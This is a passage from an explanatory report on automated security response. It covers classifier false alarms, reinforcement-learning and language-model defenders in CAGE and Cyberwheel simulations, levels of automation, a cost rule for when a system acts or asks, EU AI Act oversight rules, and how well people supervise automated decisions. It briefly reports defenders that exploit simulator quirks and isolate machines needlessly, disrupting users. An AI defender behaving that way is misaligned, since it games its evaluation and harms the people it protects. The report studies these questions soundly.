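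Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had detected at first. Their classifier's precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, averaged 0.997 over all thresholds on the ordinary test but only 0.572 on a test that included these files. Part of this drop occurred because malware made up half of the ordinary test but only about 2 per cent of the second one. The rest occurred because the files were harder to classify. Attackers can also alter a file to get it past a classifier.

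The same method works for messages and web requests, using different features. For a web request, these might be the length of each field, the share of punctuation, and the presence of words that belong in a database command rather than in a customer's name. In the image-library example, once the flaw is known, a mail gateway needs only a fixed rule against long captions. Before then, a learned classifier could help because a 5,000-byte caption is unusual.

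### Why a 0.1 per cent error rate is too high

Suppose a company's systems handle 10 million events a day, of which 100 are attacks, and a classifier catches 99 of the attacks. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless events. Its precision, the share of flagged events that are attacks, is then 99 / (99 + 10,000), or about 1 per cent.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
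|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.00001% | 1 | 99% |

The result depends heavily on the false positive rate because attacks are rare. The EMBER2024 test set has 303,000 malicious and 303,000 harmless files. A false positive rate of 1 per cent therefore produces about 3,000 false alarms alongside 286,000 correct ones, a precision of 99 per cent. With the company's mix of events, the same classifier would have a precision of about 0.1 per cent.

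If the company in the example blocked every flagged event at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would stop about a hundred legitimate messages, files and requests for every attack. Having people check the alarms first wouldn't help much, because 10,000 alarms a day at five minutes each would take more than 830 hours, the work of over a hundred analysts. Even at a rate of 0.001 per cent, about half the blocks would be mistakes. A company can block automatically only where the score is very high or a wrong block does little harm. The table is optimistic, because it assumes that the classifier still catches 99 attacks at the strictest threshold.

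Very low error rates are also hard to measure. If a classifier raised no false alarms on all 303,000 harmless test files, that would show only that its false positive rate is probably below 0.001 per cent. Confirming a rate of one in ten million would require tens of millions of harmless examples with reliable labels.

### Combining several signals

A system can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second signal before it acts. Suppose a second detector examines the same 10 million events, with the same detection rate and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and the system acts only when both detectors raise an alarm. Both will flag about 98 of the 100 attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only one harmless event in a million, or 10 a day, so precision rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent.

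But detectors often make mistakes on the same events. An administrator who repairs a computer remotely may trigger both detectors. If the second detector flags a tenth of the harmless events that the first wrongly flagged, there are 1,000 false alarms a day and precision is only 9 per cent. Signals from different sources, such as email, logins and running programs, are therefore more useful than several signals from one source.

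Microsoft uses this approach in automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender security products. The system groups alerts from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls and contains them. In the image-library example, the signals might be a malformed attachment, a mail program that starts issuing system commands, and a login to a server the user has never visited. Any one of these could be innocent, but all three within a few minutes probably indicate an attack.

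Microsoft says its system acts only with a "confidence" of at least 99 per cent. Confidence here means the precision of its detectors, measured on data from real customers, rather than a probability calculated for each case. In the company with 10 million daily events, this would allow about one false alarm a day (last row of the table). The system can probably reach this precision only because it contains attacks with several clear signs and leaves doubtful cases to analysts.

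Several actions are available:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Blocks most of its network traffic for a limited time but keeps its connection to the security service |
| Block an address | Protected machines refuse connections from an unmanaged device that the attacker uses |
| Disable an account | Suspends the account in the company's directory |
| Contain an account | Protected machines restrict the account's logins, file access and connections, but the account stays active elsewhere |

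Security staff can undo all of these. They can also exempt particular machines and accounts in advance, though Microsoft advises against it because an attacker may be using one of them.

### How fast containment is, and how often it is wrong

Microsoft has published a timeline of an attack on the direct-selling company QNET. Two detection engines raised alarms at 9:23:20, when a malicious program began to run on an employee's computer. The system decided to isolate the computer 102 seconds later, started the isolation 14 seconds after that, and completed it at 9:25:28, 128 seconds after the alarms. QNET's analysts took no action during this time and found the computer already contained.

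This is one success that Microsoft chose to publish, not an average. The 128 seconds are also counted from the first alarm, not from the break-in. Microsoft writes in one place that the employee opened the malicious file between 8:30 and 9:22, and in another that it happened at about 9:23:20, so the attacker may have had anywhere from two minutes to almost an hour.

The 99 per cent precision is also Microsoft's own figure, and Microsoft's software and experts decide which detections count as correct. If the figure is accurate, up to one containment in a hundred affects a machine or account that was not under attack. Precision does not count the attacks that the system missed.

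### Defenders that learn by trial and error

This kind of containment system responds once it is sufficiently sure that there is an incident. A defender trained by reinforcement learning also learns when to investigate, set a trap or wait. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no such defender in use on a production network as of November 2026. Nearly all the evidence on these defenders comes from simulators, because nobody can let a defender learn by making mistakes on a working network under real attack.

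The best-known simulator is CybORG, the basis of the CAGE challenges. These are public competitions organised by TTCP, a defence-research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US (*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, 2025). The first began in August 2021 (TTCP, *CAGE Challenge 4*).

The state of the simulated network includes which machines the attacker controls, but the defender sees only part of it. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the second challenge, in which the network has 13 machines and the defender receives four bits of information about each. In the fourth challenge, each defender in a team of five sees only its own part of a larger network, whose size changes from game to game. The attacker starts on a contractor's machine and can gain others when a simulated user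 falls for a phishing message.

At each of the game's 500 steps, every defender can start an action unless an earlier one is still running. A defender can analyse a machine or deploy a decoy (two steps each), remove malicious processes (three), or restore the machine from a clean copy (five). It can also block traffic between parts of the network. The best possible score is zero, and the team loses points whenever users cannot work or reach a service, or the attacker disrupts a service. Restoring every suspicious machine would be a poor strategy, because the team would lose points while users could not work.

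### What the CAGE challenges found

Learned defenders did very well in the first challenge, which had a small fixed network and two active attackers. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes how the winners trained one policy (a rule for choosing actions) against each attacker and a third to choose between them. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the winning team reports an average loss of 8.09 points over 100 steps against the more direct attacker. Since the defender loses 10 points for each step that the operational server is compromised, the attacker held that server for less than one step per game on average. But the winners had trained against the same two attackers they faced in the test.

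The best learned entry in the fourth challenge came fifth, its developers report in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). The four entries above it followed rules that people had written.

Rice and colleagues examined what the scores in this challenge measure, using two learned defenders with public code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP lost 187 points per game on average and H-MARL lost 136. About 40 points of that 51-point gap came from a one-point penalty for each order to restore a machine, which is missing from the official reward tables. H-MARL's lead therefore came mostly from issuing fewer restore orders, not from reducing the attack's effect on users.

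Scores also depend heavily on chance. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, so two runs of the same policy on the same 100 games could differ by up to 14.9 points. The top two entries on the official leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart, so their order means little. Results vary even more between training runs. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its training program, the resulting defenders lost between 190 and 317 points.

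The attacker's behaviour affects the results most. Rice and colleagues changed the standard attacker so that it gained full control of machines faster and spent more of its time disrupting services. It used the same techniques as before and only chose among them differently, but KEEP's loss rose to 1,116 points and H-MARL's to 843.

CybORG also has a problem that affects human oversight: it discards any order given while a defender is still busy with another action, and reports no error. If the discarded order was to restore a machine, CybORG still deducts the penalty for it from the score. Rice and colleagues added a simple supervisor program that ordered a restore wherever it knew the attacker to be. With the more destructive attacker, only 60.5 per cent of its orders to KEEP and 35.8 per cent of its orders to H-MARL took effect. When the supervisor waited until the defender was free, the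 scores improved by 173 and 316 points respectively. A researcher who did not know about the discarded orders could easily have concluded that supervision was of little use.

### Language models as defenders

A defender trained by reinforcement learning learns everything from its simulator, while a language model already has general knowledge about attacks. Early results still favoured reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of both kinds in the fourth CAGE challenge. Teams trained by reinforcement learning lost 493 points on average, and teams running GPT-4o-mini lost 2,547. Against one attacker, the language models did worse than no defence.

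The comparison was short, with two games per test, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then. Castro and colleagues also did not tell the language models how the game was scored, because they wanted to see how the models would behave in a realistic situation. The language models took 78 minutes for a test that the other teams finished in 45 seconds. This slowness is a serious problem for training, which requires many games, but matters less in use, where each step takes under ten seconds.

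More recent results favour language models. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, used another simulator, Cyberwheel, with networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. They divided the defence between a planner, which chooses a part of the network every five steps, and an executor, which decides at each step whether to isolate a machine there, deploy a decoy or do nothing. They trained the reinforcement-learning defender separately for each network, but used the language models without extra training. The table shows the share of all steps in which the attacker achieved its final aim of disrupting a server.

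| Planner and executor | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained by reinforcement learning | 1.22% | 5.10% | 15.20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B as planner only | 16.45% | 3.20% | 9.25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B as both | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B as both | 4.45% | 5.75% | 14.10% |
| Trendyol-70B, a security model, as both | 0.05% | 2.80% | 11.60% |

The large general model was almost perfect when it controlled both levels. It helped far less when it was only the planner, and on the largest network three language models in that role produced exactly the same results. Choosing the right action on the right machine seems harder than choosing where to look. Special training in security did not guarantee success.

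Doppalapudi and colleagues ran only 20 games per test, all from one random seed. More importantly, they reported how many attacks succeeded and failed, but not how many harmless machines the defender isolated. A defender that disconnects every machine, as in Rhode's warning, might look excellent on such measures. The simulator penalises needless isolation, but the published results leave out those penalties, so readers can't tell how much the near-perfect defence would have disrupted users.

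*Ask the Expert* (2026) combines the two methods by using a language model to guide the training of a reinforcement-learning defender, which can then act at full speed. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) uses a language model, without reinforcement learning, to plan the recovery from an attack. It reports recovery times 23 per cent shorter than those of other language models, but leaves more realistic timings to future work.

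### From the simulator to a real network

*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) explains that a simulator like CybORG represents a machine only as a set of variables. An emulated network runs real operating systems and programs, though it still has no real users or attackers. Emulation is much slower and more expensive than simulation, so most researchers train in simulation and hope that the result transfers. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which the success rate was as low as 66 per cent after a move from simulation to emulation.

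Some of the gap exists because the CybORG simulator gives defenders fewer actions than a human team would have. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) adds that a defender can learn to exploit quirks of the simulator, and that one trained in a simulation without ordinary users may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested an automated defender on an emulated network of 37 virtual machines. A program attacked the network for two hours while simulated employees sent emails and opened files. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could either switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network. It could not reverse either action, so the harm from a mistake kept growing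 until the end of the test. Nyberg and colleagues calculated the total harm by adding the harm from compromised machines to the harm from disruption the defender caused.

They trained two defenders in simulation, one without false alerts and one with a false alert rate of 1 per cent. For comparison, they tested a fixed rule that reacts to every alert, no defence, and five people experienced in reading security logs. The table gives the average total cost with simulated employees present, so lower numbers are better.

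| Defender | Attacker that explores widely | Attacker that heads for the payroll server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained without false alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Trained with false alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Human operators | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The defender trained with false alerts beat the fixed rule, which is encouraging because it had never trained on the emulated network. The defender trained without false alerts did worse than the fixed rule against both attackers. Against the attacker that headed for the payroll server, every automated defender did worse than having no defence, because that attacker compromised few valuable machines.

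False alerts were the main cause. At each check, the system had a 3.3 per cent chance of raising a false alert for each attack step it watched for, or about eight false alerts per step over the two hours. Without simulated employees, the chance was 1.7 per cent. Adding them raised the better defender's cost against the payroll attacker from 3,214 to 5,812. That defender had trained with some false alerts, but at a lower rate than on the emulated network.

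The ranking also depends on how much an organisation values keeping its machines running, and the designers of this network considered that very important. If only the attacker's damage counted, the defender trained without false alerts would usually come first, because it switched off so much. The human operators allowed somewhat more damage from the payroll attacker than the better of the two trained defenders did (2,141 against 1,655), but their own actions caused much less harm (815 against 4,157). Only three people faced that attacker, and two faced the other.

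## Which security decisions should a machine take without asking?

The automated defenders in Nyberg and colleagues' test could not ask a person before acting. A real security team can choose, for each kind of action, whether the system acts at once or waits for approval. A system that never asks can turn any false alarm into an outage, but requiring approval for every action can give attackers time to spread.

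### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for how much to leave to a machine comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways of dividing a task between an operator and a computer in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded them in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and the table applies that version to a laptop that may be infected.

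| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the analyst works out what to do |
| 2 | Lists all the possible responses |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends isolating the laptop |
| 5 | Isolates it if the analyst approves |
| 6 | Isolates it after a short delay unless the analyst objects |
| 7 | Isolates it, then tells the analyst |
| 8 | Isolates it, and tells the analyst only if asked |
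| 9 | Isolates it, and decides whether to tell the analyst |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the analyst |

Level 5 requires a person's approval and level 6 lets a person veto the action, which Baum and Laux treat as different kinds of role. From level 7 upwards, the system acts without waiting, and the levels differ mainly in how much people find out afterwards. That still matters, because people can't reverse an isolation they don't know about.

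Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The scale gives a single number to a job with several parts, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set the level separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Software in a security operations centre might collect logs and group related alerts automatically, but only recommend a response and wait for an analyst to approve it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens were more willing to automate the first two stages than decisions where a mistake could do serious harm.

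The early stages still influence the later ones, because an analyst who approves a recommendation usually sees only the evidence that the software selected. Suppose an administrator was repairing the laptop remotely, and the software left the repair ticket out of its summary. The analyst will probably approve isolating the laptop, so a person has formally made the decision but had little chance of making it correctly.

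### Levels and roles for security teams

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation. Its framework has five levels, each assigned a range on an autonomy score that runs from 0 to 1.

| Level | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Analysts read raw logs and block addresses by hand |
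| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | A model ranks alerts, and analysts approve each response |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | The system starts isolating infected machines, but waits for approval for critical servers and privileged accounts |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | The system removes phishing emails and isolates machines, and analysts step in when it reports uncertainty |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | The system contains ransomware, starts the recovery and updates its own detection models, and analysts audit it from time to time |

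Level 2 treats machines differently according to their importance. Level 4 combines actions with very different risks. Isolating a machine affects that machine, whereas a bad update to the detection models affects every later decision.

Mohsin and colleagues also propose a formula for the score:

autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

Complexity, risk and trust range from 0 to 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Trust is a weighted average of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty. Human involvement is 1 minus autonomy.

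With both weights at 0.5, blocking a known malicious address might have complexity of 0.1, risk of 0.2 and trust of 0.9, which gives a score of 0.985. Investigating a previously unknown exploit might have complexity and risk both at 0.9 and trust of 0.2, which gives 0.28. Both scores fall within the ranges that Mohsin and colleagues suggest for these tasks.

The formula works less well at the extremes. If trust is 1, the score is 1 however dangerous the task. If both weights are 1, an untrusted system with a maximally complex and risky task scores −1, which is off the scale. Defining human involvement as whatever automation leaves over is also a mistake, because a button that lets any analyst immediately reconnect a laptop increases human control without reducing automation. The formula also has no term for time, although the damage an attacker does during a delay is the main reason to act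 automatically.

In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues classified 29 functions of a security operations centre (SOC) by the kind of thinking each needs, how much attention it takes, and whether analysts do it alone, with colleagues or with other departments. Few functions would be easy to automate because they needed little thought, little attention and only one person. Most of the important ones, such as choosing a response, required slow and careful reasoning.

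They then defined four roles for AI agents:

- An Assistant recommends and summarises but never acts independently.
- An Auto-Pilot carries out scripted actions in frequent, low-risk work.
- A Companion reasons through difficult cases together with the analyst.
- An Operator decides and acts within set limits, for example to contain an attack in progress.

Yaich and colleagues place the Companion higher on their autonomy scale than the Auto-Pilot, even though the Auto-Pilot acts by itself and the Companion works alongside a person. The scale seems to measure the difficulty of the reasoning as much as the freedom to act. The classification similarly treats carrying out a security action as a good candidate for automation because it takes little thought, but an action as easy as clicking "isolate" on a hospital server could do serious harm.

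Yaich and colleagues' most practical proposal is a thirtieth function, supervising the agents themselves. Junior analysts would approve or reject the agents' proposals, more experienced analysts would adjust response strategies, and the most senior would decide which agents exist and what limits they have. Supervision would then be an assigned duty with time set aside for it. They have not yet tested the scheme in a working SOC.

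### A rule for acting or asking

These frameworks help a team describe a system, but they give little help with a particular decision. A simple comparison of expected costs does better. Suppose a system has flagged a machine and could isolate it immediately or ask an analyst first. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that the attack is real.
- *C* is the cost of isolating the machine if there is no attack.
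- *d* is the extra damage a real attacker does while the system waits for an answer.
- *h* is the cost of asking, mainly the analyst's time.

If the system acts alone, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it asks, the company pays *h* every time and suffers the extra damage *d* with probability *p*. Assume for now that the analyst always judges correctly. A real attack then ends in isolation either way, so the ordinary disruption from a justified isolation cancels out. The system should act alone if

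(1 − *p*)*C* < *pd* + *h*

In an invented example, the probability that an attack is real is *p* = 0.8, and asking a person costs *h* = $30. Wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs $500, and waiting during a real attack costs $20,000. Acting alone has an expected cost of 0.2 × $500 = $100, and asking has an expected cost of 0.8 × $20,000 + $30 = $16,030, so the system should isolate the laptop immediately.

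For a hospital server, a wrong isolation costs $200,000 and waiting during an attack costs $30,000. The expected cost of acting alone is 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000, while the expected cost of asking is 0.8 × $30,000 + $30 = $24,030. The system should ask, even though the evidence of an attack is as strong as before.

The same inequality can be solved for the probability at which the system should stop asking:

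*p* > (*C* − *h*) / (*C* + *d*)

This threshold is about 2.3 per cent for the laptop and 87 per cent for the server. A company that uses one confidence threshold for all its machines will therefore be too cautious with some and reckless with others. The laptop figure also looks too low in practice. At 2.3 per cent, the system would make about 42 wrong isolations for every correct one. Employees whose laptops were repeatedly isolated might find ways around the security software, and the $500 does not include that cost.

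The rule also works for patches if *p* is the probability that the patch is correct. About 61 per cent of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash in PatchBench were correct. Suppose a bad patch costs $50,000, a programmer's review costs $200, and leaving the flaw open for another day adds $500 in expected damage. The expected cost of releasing the patch without review is 0.39 × $50,000 = $19,500, and the expected cost of asking first is 0.61 × $500 + $200 = $505. This is probably why the patching products of 2026 wait for a developer's approval while Microsoft's containment system acts without asking. If attackers were already using the flaw, releasing the patch without review could become the better choice, but only if a day's delay added more than about $32,000 in expected damage.

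### When the answer changes

The laptop case is so one-sided that moderate errors in the numbers would not change the conclusion. The hospital case is much more sensitive to such errors. The table's base case assumes that an analyst answers within an hour and that damage grows steadily with the delay. The last row also assumes that a missed attack causes a further $300,000 of damage.

| Hospital server | Acting alone | Asking first | Better choice |
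|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $40,000 | $24,030 | Ask |
| The true probability is 0.9 | $20,000 | $27,030 | Act |
| The analyst takes two hours | $40,000 | $48,030 | Act |
| The analyst misses 10% of real attacks and approves 20% of wrong isolations | $40,000 | $56,030 | Act |

The first change concerns calibration. A score of 0.8 is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the cases with that score turn out to be real attacks. Many models rank cases sensibly but give uncalibrated scores, and a system that is well calibrated overall may still be poorly calibrated for servers, where administrators often do unusual things. Calibration for hospital servers is hard to check because serious alerts on them are rare. If 16 out of 20 past cases were real, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent, a range that includes the 87 per cent threshold.

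The second change is in staffing. An analyst may answer within minutes at two in the afternoon but take hours at two in the morning. With these numbers, asking becomes the worse choice once the wait exceeds about 100 minutes. Each extra question also lengthens the queue and increases the damage from waiting for the others, so asking becomes less useful when a system asks about everything.

In the last row, the analyst is no longer always right, and most of the additional cost comes from real attacks that the analyst dismisses. How often reviewers make such mistakes therefore matters as much to the decision as the machine's accuracy, and a company that has measured only the machine's accuracy cannot tell whether asking an analyst helps.

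Often the best choice is to take a partial measure and ask at the same time. Suppose the system could block the hospital server's connections to the internet but leave it available to the wards. This costs $5,000 whether or not there is an attack, and reduces the damage during the wait from $30,000 to $3,000. The expected cost is $5,000 + 0.8 × $3,000 + $30 = $7,430, far less than either isolating the server or only waiting. Designing more partial measures like this may do more good than improving the detector by a few percentage points.

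The $200,000 for the hospital server is an average, and it might include a small chance that a patient dies because a doctor cannot see a test result. Few hospitals would accept that risk to lower the average cost by a few thousand dollars. For such machines, it makes more sense to forbid automatic isolation, or to allow it only when a backup is already running.

The rule also considers one decision at a time. If a faulty detection update flags 5,000 laptops at once, the damage is much more than 5,000 times $500, because the company stops working. The probabilities are also not independent, because one mistake produced all the alerts. A system that may isolate a single laptop without asking should therefore ask before isolating the hundredth within an hour. An attacker might also create false evidence to trigger isolation, in which case *p* depends on what the attacker knows about the rule.

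### Speed, staffing and the case for restraint

The argument for more autonomy starts with the number of alerts. Mohsin and colleagues quote a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 per cent of them, and another source for the claim that over 40 per cent of SOCs are understaffed. They variously put the share of false alerts at 80 per cent, 90 per cent and "up to 99%", so these numbers are only a rough guide. But if a team leaves about 3,000 alerts a day unread, requests for a human decision will often go unanswered, and a real attack can then do all its damage before anyone responds.

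Automation can also reduce the strain on analysts. Yaich and colleagues cite a 2024 framework that adjusted the agents' autonomy to the analysts' workload and reduced self-reported fatigue by 30 per cent in exercises. Tired analysts presumably judge worse, so automating simple decisions may help them make difficult ones better.

The most common argument for letting a machine act without asking is that attacks move quickly. This argument is strong for ransomware, which can encrypt many machines within minutes, but weaker for other attacks. According to an IBM report that Mohsin and colleagues cite, organisations in 2024 took an average of 204 days to identify a breach and another 73 to contain it. When an attacker has been in the network for six months, saving an hour on approval makes little difference, and better detection would help more than letting the machine act without approval.

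The case for less autonomy rests on information the machine lacks. An analyst may know that the finance department is closing its books tonight, or that a strange login belongs to a contractor who started on Monday. This may be part of why the human operators in Nyberg and colleagues' test caused so much less disruption than the trained defenders. But those defenders could not reverse their actions, so the result is weaker evidence about a system that can undo an isolation in seconds.

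Greater autonomy also requires a defined workflow, which many teams lack. According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a security vendor's summary of a survey by the training organisation SANS, 79 per cent of SOCs use AI tools but only 36 per cent have built them into a defined workflow. A team without one has probably not agreed which actions need approval, and its analysts may each apply a different rule.

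The case for letting the system act without asking is strongest when attacks are fast and the responses are frequent, reversible and cause little disruption. It is weakest for disruptive actions on unusual machines, where the system has the least experience and a person is most likely to know something relevant.

### What analysts want

Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about how they would like to handle tasks at two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred tasks to be done either entirely by people or entirely by machines, and showed little interest in sharing the work as most frameworks expect. Tilbury and Flowerday see this preference as an obstacle to automation, which they advise companies to introduce gradually.

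The survey measured preferences, not performance, so it does not show that mixtures work badly. Still, the analysts may be right. Someone who approves a machine's proposals all day is responsible for them but has little control over them, and the work is dull. Yaich and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

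The decision rule can accommodate this preference. A company can let the system handle ordinary laptops completely and give analysts full charge of hospital servers, including the investigation. The SOC then uses both people and machines, but most individual decisions clearly belong to one or the other. Analysts would still have to audit the automated decisions, because otherwise nobody would notice when the laptop rule stopped working.

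### Who owns a bad automated change

When Zorz asked in an interview who is responsible if an AI-written patch closes one flaw and opens another, GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira replied that GitHub is accountable for the quality of its suggested fixes, while customers decide what to merge. Both responsibilities apply in the case Zorz described, because GitHub suggested a bad fix and the customer merged it. Oliveira did not say that GitHub would pay for the damage, and his answer was not a contractual commitment.

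The division assumes that a customer looks at each change, but automatic containment skips that step. If Microsoft's isolation of the QNET computer had been a mistake, blaming the analyst on duty would make little sense. The customer made its decision earlier, when somebody switched the feature on and chose which machines to exempt.

Responsibility for automatic actions therefore belongs mostly with the people who set the limits, and with the vendor if the product did not perform as promised. This requires a company to name an owner for each type of automatic action before enabling it. The owner of the laptop rule, for example, would approve the estimates of *p*, *C* and *d*, review mistakes and have the authority to turn the rule off. The business should help set *C*, since a payroll outage mostly hurts people outside the security team.

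A reviewer who only clicks "approve" can end up with responsibility that belongs to someone else. If the queue allows twenty seconds per decision, whoever designed it has more influence over the error rate than the reviewer does.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, lists what the people overseeing such a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

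- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a system that acts by default can comply if people can monitor, override and stop it. The exception is certain systems that identify people by their biometric data, for which at least two people must separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

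The duty to make oversight possible falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of duties between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the system, because the context in which people work also causes automation bias. It adds that a duty to enable "awareness" is hard to enforce. A provider can add a warning to the approval screen, but that does not help an analyst who has twenty seconds per alert.

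Most security tools will probably not have to meet these requirements. The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But recital 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes". The Commission's draft guidelines also exclude these components, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties. The exclusion applies only to the critical infrastructure category, so a security tool could still be high-risk for another reason.

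The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on the draft guidelines, lists as high-risk a tool that looks for anomalies in the operation of an electricity grid to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns. A tool that monitors the grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts security staff is not high-risk. The page also classes as not high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid operation so that a human operator can check them, although this sounds almost the same as the high-risk example.

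The European Commission's security example describes a tool that only raises alerts and runs independently of the systems that control the grid. The Commission gives no example of a tool that can disconnect a control computer by itself. Such a tool might have a purely cybersecurity purpose, but it could interrupt the power supply if it isolated a computer by mistake. The exclusion depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, strengthened this approach. Its recitals define a safety function by whether the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. On that reading, a tool that isolates machines could do serious physical harm by mistake and still not be high-risk.

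The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the category that includes critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The July amendment postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. By October the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

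Whatever the risk category, the amended Act requires providers and deployers of AI systems to support their staff's understanding of AI, a weaker duty than the earlier requirement to ensure it. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, may also apply to security products. For now, a company that wants its containment system to have a stop button, a record of decisions and a person with the authority to overrule it will mostly have to ask for them in the contract.

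## How well do people supervise automated security decisions?

A person who can overrule a machine will correct some of its errors but also overrule some of its correct decisions. If the machine is usually right, the new mistakes can easily outnumber the corrections. Few experiments have tested this with security staff and an AI that is sometimes wrong. In the most informative one, analysts working with an AI agent made fewer correct decisions than the agent would have made alone.

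### When supervision improves the result

Suppose a system is right with probability *a*. Its supervisor corrects a wrong decision with probability *c* and wrongly overrules a correct one with probability *w*. The final decision is right if the system was right and the supervisor left it alone, or if the system was wrong and the supervisor corrected it:

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

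A system that is right 95 per cent of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. A supervisor who corrects 30 per cent of those errors fixes 15 of them, but if the supervisor also overrules 5 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 47 or 48 new errors. Their joint accuracy is 91.75 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the system alone.

Supervision raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*, which means that

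*c* / *w* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

| Accuracy of the system | How many times larger *c* must be than *w* | Largest acceptable *w* if *c* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.3% |

The better the system, the harder it is for a person to improve on it, and experiments outside security show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers with only small human checks, but the older meta-analysis of 106 studies had found much the same. *Faster AI,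 Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the older meta-analysis, combining the two gave a gain of 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

Accuracy weights all errors equally, though they are rarely equally harmful. The supervisor in the example introduces about 3.2 errors for each one corrected, so supervision is still worthwhile if a corrected error would have done more than about 3.2 times as much harm as an introduced one. This could happen, for instance, if the supervisor catches intrusions that the system missed but isolates a few laptops unnecessarily. If the supervisor mostly reconnects infected machines, supervision is even worse than the accuracy suggests.

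Even a supervisor who does not improve individual decisions may be needed to stop a mass error, such as a faulty update that isolates thousands of laptops.

### How supervision goes wrong

The values of *c* and *w* depend on the supervisor's habits, workload and experience with the system. Automation bias lowers *c*. For example, an analyst may notice that a login came from a country where the company has no staff, but close the alert anyway because the system labelled it harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Automation bias is therefore probably worse when an approval screen needs one click to accept a decision but a written justification to reject it.

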